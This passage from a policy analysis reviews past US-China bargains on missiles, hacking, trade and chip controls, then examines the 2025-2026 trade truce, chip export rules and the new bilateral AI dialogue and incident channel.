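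Visits cost American exporters very little and can help them, since officials approve a sale more readily if they can check on it later. But when a visit fails, the exporter loses the customer. A visit also shows only that a machine is in place on a particular day. That is somewhat useful for tracking large AI chip installations, but almost useless for tracking a model's weights, which anyone with access can copy while leaving the original in place.

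### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

In the summer of 2015, the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen American trade secrets. A week before Xi's visit to Washington in late September, Obama told American business leaders that the measures would put "significant strains" on relations if the problem continued. Xi had already sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks.

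On 25 September the two presidents promised that their governments would not "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise covered theft of trade secrets and other confidential business information intended to give companies or industries a competitive advantage. The governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this worked, and officials would have a hotline.

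The agreement's wording let a government deny that it had "knowingly" supported a freelance hacker. It also allowed ordinary spying on governments and armies, because both countries meant to continue it. It would therefore not have forbidden a theft that Washington had discovered earlier that year, in which hackers whom American officials linked to China took the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office.

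China made the larger formal concession by accepting a distinction it had long refused to recognise, between spying for the state and stealing for companies. The United States maintained that it already did not steal for its companies, so its real contribution was to hold back the sanctions. American companies took on no new duty and stood to gain if the thefts stopped.

There was no inspection, but private security firms provided a reasonable substitute because they were watching many of the company networks that held the stolen files. One of these firms, FireEye, examined 72 groups of hackers that it believed to be based in China or working for Chinese interests. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) identified 262 successful break-ins by these groups from early 2013 onwards, 182 of them at American organisations. The number of active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer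 than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Private security executives and government advisers concluded that China seemed to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

It is hard to credit the agreement with most of the decline in break-ins, which started in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. Lawfare read FireEye's chart as showing 60 to 70 active break-ins a month in 2014 and fewer than ten since the autumn of 2015, so most of the drop had happened by the time of the agreement or soon after.

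Several other explanations fit the dates at least as well:

- **Indictments.** In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, the first such charges against officials of a foreign state. The decline began within weeks. John Carlin, the prosecutor who led this work, recounted the case when he discussed the fall in attacks with MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.
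- **Xi's reforms.** Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain. Some of the theft may have been a side business that these campaigns ended.
- **The threat of sanctions.** FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that someone might have arranged it to avoid embarrassing him.
- **Better concealment.** FireEye could count only the break-ins that it detected. After a report exposed one group's main tool, the group replaced it with tools that were harder to detect.

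Better concealment probably explains some of the decline but not most of it, since 72 groups would have had to become much stealthier at about the same time. FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change in how the groups worked. It attributed the decline to a combination of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and treated the agreement as one event in a longer shift. That seems right, though its data cannot separate the effect of the indictments from that of reforms in the same months. Pressure probably changed Chinese behaviour first, and the agreement then gave Xi a dignified way to confirm the change and Washington a standard to hold him to.

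The theft continued even in the quiet period. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three groups entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals for them, although FireEye did not see them take anything. Other intruders collected files on navigation software. The software has both military and commercial uses, so an outsider could not tell whether the theft broke the agreement or was spying that it allowed.

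American officials later concluded that China had broken its promise. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three people at a security company in Guangzhou with hacking three firms, and some of the alleged thefts took place after September 2015. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that the Chinese government was still conducting and supporting theft from American companies' networks. That December prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said the campaign violated the 2015 commitment. Beijing denied the charges.

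The agreement therefore held, imperfectly, for perhaps two years. It may have failed partly because the hacking moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were better at hiding it. China also had less to lose by breaking the agreement. In 2015 Xi could protect a good economic relationship by showing restraint, but by late 2018 Washington had already put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods.

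### The Phase One trade deal

Those tariffs led to the next bargain, the Phase One deal, which President Trump and Vice Premier Liu He signed on 15 January 2020. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at its 2017 rate. The United States halved a 15% tariff on about $120 billion of Chinese goods and dropped a further round, but it kept the 25% tariff on about $250 billion.

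The deal's technology chapter addressed a long-standing complaint from American companies that Chinese officials made them hand over know-how in exchange for permission to do business. It barred both governments from requiring or pressuring foreign companies to transfer technology as part of an acquisition, joint venture or other investment, or as a condition of a licence. Any transfer had to be voluntary and on market terms. The chapter also barred both governments from supporting investments abroad meant to acquire technology in industries favoured by their own market-distorting industrial plans.

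Anyone could check the purchases against monthly trade figures. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, did so and found that China had bought 57% of the total it had committed to. It bought none of the additional $200 billion. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain part of the shortfall, but the target was unrealistic from the start.

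The promise not to force technology transfers was much harder to check. An official can hint in a meeting that he wants a foreign company's designs, and a company that depends on his approval has good reason not to complain. A Chinese law forbidding officials to force such transfers had taken effect two weeks before the deal. In May 2024 the US Trade Representative concluded that many of the practices had continued and that some had become more aggressive.

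The deal did let a country impose whatever tariffs it considered proportionate if ministers could not settle its complaint. The other country could not retaliate against tariffs imposed in good faith, but it could leave the deal. By the end of 2024 Washington had not used this remedy over either the purchases or the technology chapter. Doing so might have ended the deal, including parts that American banks and farmers valued. Tariffs also cost American industry money. Several groups of economists found that US importers had paid nearly all of the earlier ones.

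### The first official talks on AI

On 15 November 2023, President Joe Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Neither promised anything else on AI, although China also agreed to resume military contacts and to act against exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, a diplomat responsible for relations with North America, led the Chinese one. The delegations explained their approaches to AI safety and regulation but issued no joint statement and announced no next step. In separate accounts afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

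Those accounts suggest that the meeting produced so little partly because Washington wanted to discuss AI's dangers separately from its chip controls, while Beijing saw the controls as part of the same subject. The agenda was also very broad, and neither side had a specific promise to ask of the other. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

Biden and Xi did agree on one narrow point when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry both published the commitment, along with a vaguer line about developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

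The Lima statement required no visible change from either country. The United States had already adopted a policy in 2022 of keeping humans in control of decisions to use its nuclear weapons, and there is no public sign that China had planned to let a machine make them. The statement does not define human control, so a president who approves a launch within minutes because a computer has reported an attack would presumably still comply. Neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command system, and the statement sets no penalty for breaking it. It cost American companies nothing, since it restricts what governments do with their weapons.

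The agreement still achieved more than the Geneva talks had. The two leaders publicly agreed on one use of AI that neither wanted, without settling their dispute over chips. Outsiders cannot tell whether they have kept the promise.

### What made some promises last

The bargains that held for a time covered a narrow subject, included some way to check compliance, and carried a penalty that the other side expected to suffer if it broke the terms. Bargains missing at least one of these did worse, as the table shows.

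| Promise | Way of checking | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile exports, 1992–2000 | US intelligence | Blocked satellite exports | Some restraint on whole missiles, little on technology |
| End-use visits, 2004 | Visits on site | None fixed in advance | Routine at first, later obstructed |
| End-use visits, 2022 | Visits on site | Blacklisting by a deadline | Visits resumed within weeks |
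| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Security firms' data | Sanctions and indictments | Fewer known thefts for about two years |
| Phase One purchases, 2020 | Trade figures | Tariffs, never used | Missed by a wide margin |
| Phase One technology chapter, 2020 | Companies' complaints | Tariffs, never used | Many practices continued |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | None | None | Unknown |

The end-use visits come closest to a fair test, because the promise and the method of checking stayed the same while the penalty changed. The Phase One purchases were easy to measure, but measurement did not help when Washington was unwilling to act on the results. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, though, and China may have kept only the promises that required it to give up the least. The Congressional Research Service noted in 1996 that China gave up little by agreeing to limits on spreading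 weapons, since it could go on modernising its own.

Penalties that also hurt American companies are harder to sustain. Satellite makers lobbied against the 1993 sanctions, and trade officials resisted penalties over the ring magnets. The 2022 threat was easier to sustain because most of the harm would have fallen on the Chinese companies that BIS named. Rewards matter too. After November 2000, Washington resumed the paperwork for satellite launches but approved no launches, so Beijing gained little from its promise.

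The science agreement survived for 45 years with almost no enforcement, because both sides wanted what it produced and either could stop at any time. An exchange of AI incident warnings might work the same way if each government finds the other's warnings useful. A limit on AI models would be more like the missile and hacking bargains, in which one side had something to gain by cheating. It would also require Washington to make American companies stop developing a technology at home, which none of the earlier bargains did. In all of those, the American concessions were lifting sanctions, cutting tariffs or allowing exports.

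## Chips and rare earths in the trade talks of 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration meant to keep its first broad controls on AI chips, announced on 7 October 2022, out of bargains of this kind. The controls required companies to get a licence, which BIS would usually refuse, to sell China the fastest AI chips or the machines for making advanced ones. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories produce advanced chips. In August 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Chinese officials in Beijing that the United States would not negotiate on matters of national security. But in July 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had used permission to sell Nvidia's H20 chip as a "negotiating chip" in its trade talks with China.

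### Geneva and London, May and June 2025

By mid-April 2025 the United States had raised its new tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China had responded with tariffs of 125%. On 4 April China also began requiring export licences for seven of the 17 rare earth metals. Several rare earths are used in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

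On 12 May, after talks in Geneva, each government cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) announced that the deal would "eliminate retaliation". American officials took this to include the rare-earth licences, but China kept the licensing system and approved few applications. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it ran short of magnets. Beijing complained that, the day after the deal, BIS had warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world might break American export rules.

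In late May the Commerce Department retaliated with new export controls. It told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which make most of the software used to design advanced chips, to stop selling that software to China without a licence. It also restricted exports of jet-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. Negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June and agreed that China would speed up its rare-earth licences and the United States would lift the new restrictions. The software companies could sell to China again in early July.

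Both governments had traded away pressure they had applied for only weeks. The American software companies lost about six weeks of Chinese business, and the United States got back some of the rare earth supply it had in March. China kept its licensing system and could slow approvals again at any time.

### Busan, October 2025

On 30 September 2025 BIS published the "affiliates rule", which extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by them. Until then a listed Chinese company could often buy American goods through a subsidiary that was not on the list. On 9 October China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which added five metals and, for the first time, covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long controlled chips made abroad with American technology in the same way. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff,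 then met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists each side's promises. The United States would suspend the affiliates rule and its measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding for one year from 10 November 2025, and keep its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended for the same year. It also cut its fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10%, according to the law-firm summary *United States and China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal* (2025).

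China would suspend the October rare-earth controls worldwide, drop the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March, and end its investigations of American chip companies. It would also buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years. The annual figure was slightly less than China had bought in 2024, so American farmers recovered most of the market they had lost in the trade war.

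Busan differed from London because of the affiliates rule. BIS had written the rule to close a gap in its security controls, and Washington suspended it three weeks after China threatened to restrict rare earths. The White House was too optimistic in saying that China's new general licences for rare earths would mean "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". The licensing system of April 2025 is still in force, Global Rift notes, and it covers dysprosium and terbium, which magnets need to work at high temperatures. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026), an analysis for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports that in May 2026 the laser maker Coherent and the engine maker GE Aerospace still could not get the rare earths they wanted.

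### Nvidia's H20 and H200

Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to the agreement on magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China in return for export licences. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

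The arrangement raised little money because Chinese officials discouraged the country's firms from buying the H20. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, which the company denied. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and a 15% share of that would be $7.5 million.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, and that the government would take 25%. In January 2026 BIS, which had normally refused licences for such chips, began reviewing each application case by case. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China, and Nvidia could send China no more than half the volume it sold at home. Testing the chips in the United States also solved the constitutional problem, because they come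 from Taiwan and the government could charge an import tariff when they arrived.

Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. But in July he told Congress there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

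By then the main obstacle was in China. Beijing let the first H200s in only in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, and decided on each import separately. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States allowed each Chinese company up to 100,000 chips, but the companies had to keep most of that allowance outside the mainland. In mid-September, Stan reported that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than depend on better American hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

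Some sales continued during the standstill. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended in October 2026. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of what ten companies with an allowance of 75,000 each could have bought. Some of these chips may have gone to Chinese companies' data centres abroad, which would explain how sales rose while customs officers were turning deliveries away.

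On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped the sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated the H200 arrangement with Trump. The licences probably earned Washington little goodwill, because Beijing mostly declined to accept the chips. Chinese officials have shown more interest in other items. In 2025 they asked for easier access to high-bandwidth memory, the Financial Times reported, and they have consistently wanted to reopen the controls on chipmaking machines, which would help China replace Nvidia altogether.

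### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November BIS released a rule to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and it took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. One H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s.

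Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. The new limit will cause problems for Chinese companies that Beijing had told to keep their H200s abroad, because a large data centre that serves them now needs US permission to add chips.

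*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. BIS normally drafts such rules, but according to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks with Beijing, therefore also helped write the newest chip controls.

China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and were friendly in public but did not settle the chip dispute (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

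### Where the truce stands in December 2026

The two governments have extended the Busan truce by only two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the pause in the affiliates rule, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November China prolonged the pause in its rare-earth controls. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) describes the separate timetable for China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium, and ammunition makers use antimony.

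| Suspended measure | Suspension first ran to | Now runs to |
|---|---|---|
| Higher US "reciprocal" tariffs | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| US affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero expects Xi's officials to "negotiate night and day" with friendly parts of Trump's team before then. She told China Money Network that China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" (*Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026).

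### China's leverage, old and new

Rare earths give Beijing leverage because lacking even a small quantity can stop a large factory, as Ford found, and because other suppliers cannot expand quickly. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price, but new mines and refineries take years to build. Licensing also lets Chinese officials apply pressure without announcing it, by approving applications more slowly, so American negotiators have to argue about whether China has broken its word at all.

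On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

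These rules would hurt American industry much less today than a rare-earth cutoff would, because American companies have already downloaded the weights of most of the Chinese models they use. The rules could matter more if Chinese laboratories took the lead and stopped publishing their best models. They would also give Beijing something to suspend in a future deal. China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China, which shows that it will keep AI companies from leaving its control. The stated aim of preventing misuse may also be sincere, since American officials give the same reason for some of their own controls.

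### The dispute over linkage

People who favour trading chips for cooperation argue that a full rare-earth cutoff would stop American factories within weeks, including some that make weapons, while the harm from selling China an older chip is gradual and uncertain. They also say a temporary deal gives the United States time to develop other supplies, and that Washington can reimpose a control it has only suspended. Supporters also want American companies to stay in the Chinese market. Huang said in April that "to concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported. Lutnick argued in 2025 that selling China Nvidia's less advanced chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

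Critics reply that such deals give up security in return for soybean sales. Farm purchases last a season and often restore trade that a tariff war interrupted, whereas a chip can train models for years. Harding approved of the deals Trump made in Beijing in May because sensitive sectors stayed closed to China. He argued that the harm from opening them would have outweighed any economic benefit. He also worried that linkage could spread to other subjects, for example if China offered to delay rare-earth controls in return for a delay in American arms sales to Taiwan.

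Critics also say that each trade encourages Beijing to create a new threat. The events of 2025 partly support this. China introduced export licences in April and won a deal in June, then announced broader controls in October and won a suspension of the affiliates rule within three weeks. But Washington did the same with chip-design software, and its affiliates rule had at least partly provoked the October controls. Both governments learned that a new restriction is useful in negotiations even if they never mean to keep it.

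The argument about dependence looks weaker after 2026. Beijing refused most of the H200s it could have had, so selling older chips cannot have kept many Chinese developers on Nvidia's products. The argument about stability has held up better. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* judged in May that China wanted to forestall new American tariffs and export controls, and the truce did not prevent the November rule. But China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban eight days after BIS released the rule, which suggests that Beijing too values the truce enough to keep it despite the rule.

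The two sides might agree that it is safer to trade away an export control created for bargaining than one that protects security. The United States created the software restrictions of May 2025 for bargaining, and lifting them left it no less secure than it had been in April. The affiliates rule did protect security, because it restricted listed Chinese companies from buying through their subsidiaries. The longer it stays suspended, the more time those companies have to do so.

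### Bills to limit the president's choices

Several members of Congress want to make chip controls harder to trade away. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act on 4 December 2025, four days before Trump announced the H200 decision. The bill would require the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than those China could already buy, and would have made the H200 sales of 2026 illegal.

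The AI OVERWATCH Act, from the Republican congressman Brian Mast, would instead treat sales of advanced chips somewhat like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing them, and Congress would have 30 days to pass a resolution blocking the sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. The bill would be a limited check on a president, because he could veto the resolution and Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override him. Congress has never blocked an arms sale through such a resolution.

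A fixed ban would remove chips from the negotiations more effectively, but it would also prevent the president from making a good trade. It might strengthen American negotiators in one respect, since they could truthfully tell Beijing that the decision was not theirs. Any of these bills not enacted by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, a week before the trade truce ends. New versions seem likely, since Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense congressional oversight of chip controls after the Nvidia scandal.

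### Whether chips can stay out of the AI talks

Stanciuc reported that the September talks in New York excluded controls on both AI chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Stan, Trade Representative Greer said after the May summit that chip controls had not come up there either. The Board of Trade, which the two governments set up this year, deals only with "non-sensitive goods". On paper, at least, Washington has moved back towards its 2022 position.

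There are good reasons to keep the subjects apart. If the United States traded chips for warnings about AI accidents, Beijing would have an incentive to withhold warnings until it got more. China could also keep the chips and stop sending warnings at any time. Selling chips could narrow the American lead, which Bessent credits with bringing China to the talks. The Geneva talks of 2024 had already stalled partly over chip controls.

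So far the separation has worked. Xi agreed in September to a dialogue and an incident channel without getting looser chip controls, although looser controls were among his main requests. Three days after BIS released its remote-access rule, the two leaders pledged in Shenzhen to cooperate more on AI, according to the Chinese account that China Money Network cites. That pledge is better evidence that the separation works than any official statement, because Beijing had an obvious opportunity to make the AI talks conditional and did not take it.

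China could still suspend the AI dialogue over another dispute. It suspended arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 over weapons sales to Taiwan, and in 2022 it broke off climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island. The same officials handle trade and AI on both sides, so they can easily move a demand from one agenda to the other. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who said that the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could all strain relations. If the truce lapses on 10 January, Beijing would lose little by suspending the AI dialogue.

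How long the separation lasts probably depends on what Washington asks for. Beijing gives up almost nothing by exchanging warnings, so it has little reason to demand anything in return. But Chinese negotiators would almost certainly want looser chip controls before accepting a limit on the capability of frontier models. Chinese laboratories would have to stop at that limit while American ones kept several times as much computing power, which they could use to run more copies of their models or to move ahead quickly if the agreement collapsed.

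## The 2026 AI dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments have agreed to hold an AI dialogue and open an incident channel, but they have published almost nothing about which events would go through the channel or who would answer.

### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing during Trump's state visit of 13–15 May. On the way home, Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal groups. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) pointed out that this moved the subject from the two countries' military rivalry towards a shared threat. The Wire China reported that American media had expected a wider agenda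 that included autonomous weapons and unexpected behaviour by AI systems.

China was quicker to call the result an agreement. Its foreign ministry said on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would take place before Xi's visit to the United States.

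The AI talks began on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, where Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng and Li Chenggang. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the talks as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Diplomats had led the 2024 AI talks, but the trade negotiators met more often, which made them a steadier channel, according to an analysis from Fudan University.

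Bessent's proposed alerts would cover only AI incidents serious enough to count as national-security events. Stanciuc, citing Nikkei, reported that the American side also intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Li called the talks "not bad". China's official account listed AI among the subjects but did not mention Bessent's proposal.

The summit of 24 and 25 September followed several weeks of heated argument about AI. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States. The tone was milder at the White House, where Xi told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious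 use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

### Two texts for one agreement

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own text the next day. The passages on AI in the two texts are only a few sentences long and almost the same.

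| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on establishing it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on SI's risks and benefits | To exchange views on AI's risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
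| Channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The difference in names could cause trouble in a dispute. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so a literal reader could argue that the channel covers no existing system. But the administration uses the term for all AI, so both governments presumably have the same accidents in mind.

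The AI passages set no date for opening the channel and name no office to run it. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

### What happened in November

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, which he hoped would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times reported that he still described the alert channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, which suggests it was not yet working.

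Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi asked for more coordination against AI's security risks and that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The Chinese account mentions neither a session of the AI dialogue nor the incident channel.

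There is no public sign that officials held the promised November session as a separate event. Ng reported that the Chinese commerce ministry announced the Board of Trade's first meeting, held by video on 13 November. The ministry announced no AI session, so there probably was none. The two governments may have decided that the leaders' conversation was enough, or officials may have met in Shenzhen without saying so.

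Bessent claimed a different result, telling CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That would go well beyond the 2024 statement in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying once that the agreement covers "any military decisions" and once that it covers only major operations. The narrower version might allow a drone to choose a single target by itself. China's account includes only Xi's general phrase about human control, so it is hard to say what Beijing thinks it accepted.

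The September passages on AI include no task for the leaders' next meeting, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. That meeting would be a natural place to announce that the channel is open and name the contacts on each side.

### What China wants from the talks

Beijing seems to value the dialogue partly for its own sake. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares China's approach to the earlier AI talks with its approach to climate talks, which it used to help keep relations stable. American officials treated the AI talks as a way to manage security risks. China's approach may explain why it could agree to a channel with no published terms. It also makes the channel easier to suspend, because a government that treats talks as a sign of good relations can stop them to show that relations are bad.

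China also wants a large part in writing the world's AI rules. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said on 23 October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xinhua's Japanese-language *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) explains that his ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of such rules. Bessent had said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". Both governments therefore see the bilateral talks as a possible starting point for global norms, but they disagree about whose norms to use and which institution should be central.

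In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a way to share AI with developing countries and align national rules and technical standards. At the Shanghai conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, Asia Times reported. China's offer appeals to countries that cannot afford closed American models and can download Chinese ones for free. American companies could lose business if those countries adopt standards that suit Chinese products, but a warning line between the two governments would hardly affect that risk.

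China also wants to limit American controls. In June the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, argued against an "AI Iron Curtain" that would divide the technology into rival spheres, according to the South China Morning Post. The Fudan analysis treats advanced chips as the most easily checked test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. If Chinese officials share that view, they may keep raising chips in a dialogue that Washington wants to confine to safety.

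### How a warning would reach Beijing

A warning has to pass through several hands before a Chinese official can read it. The public documents settle little of that route.

| Step | Settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what counts | Nothing; Bessent proposed a national-security threshold | The definition |
| Detecting the incident | Nothing | Who must keep watch, and how |
| Reporting it to Washington | California requires some reports; federal reporting is voluntary | Whether federal law will require reports |
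| Deciding to warn Beijing | Nothing | Which official decides, and how fast |
| Sending the warning | A channel will exist | The offices, the form of message and the hours |
| Responding | Nothing | Whether the receiver must reply, help or keep the warning secret |

International health rules offer one way to define an incident. Under the World Health Organization's regulations, officials ask four questions about an outbreak:

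1. Is its effect on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Could it spread to other countries?
4. Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify the organization within 24 hours. An AI version could keep the first three questions and replace the fourth with "Might the other government mistake the event for an attack?"

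A clear definition does not guarantee a prompt warning. China had been bound by the 24-hour rule for more than a decade when a pneumonia cluster appeared in Wuhan, yet the World Health Organization learned of the cluster on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the local health authority's website and other public reports. It asked Beijing for details the next day and got them on 3 January.

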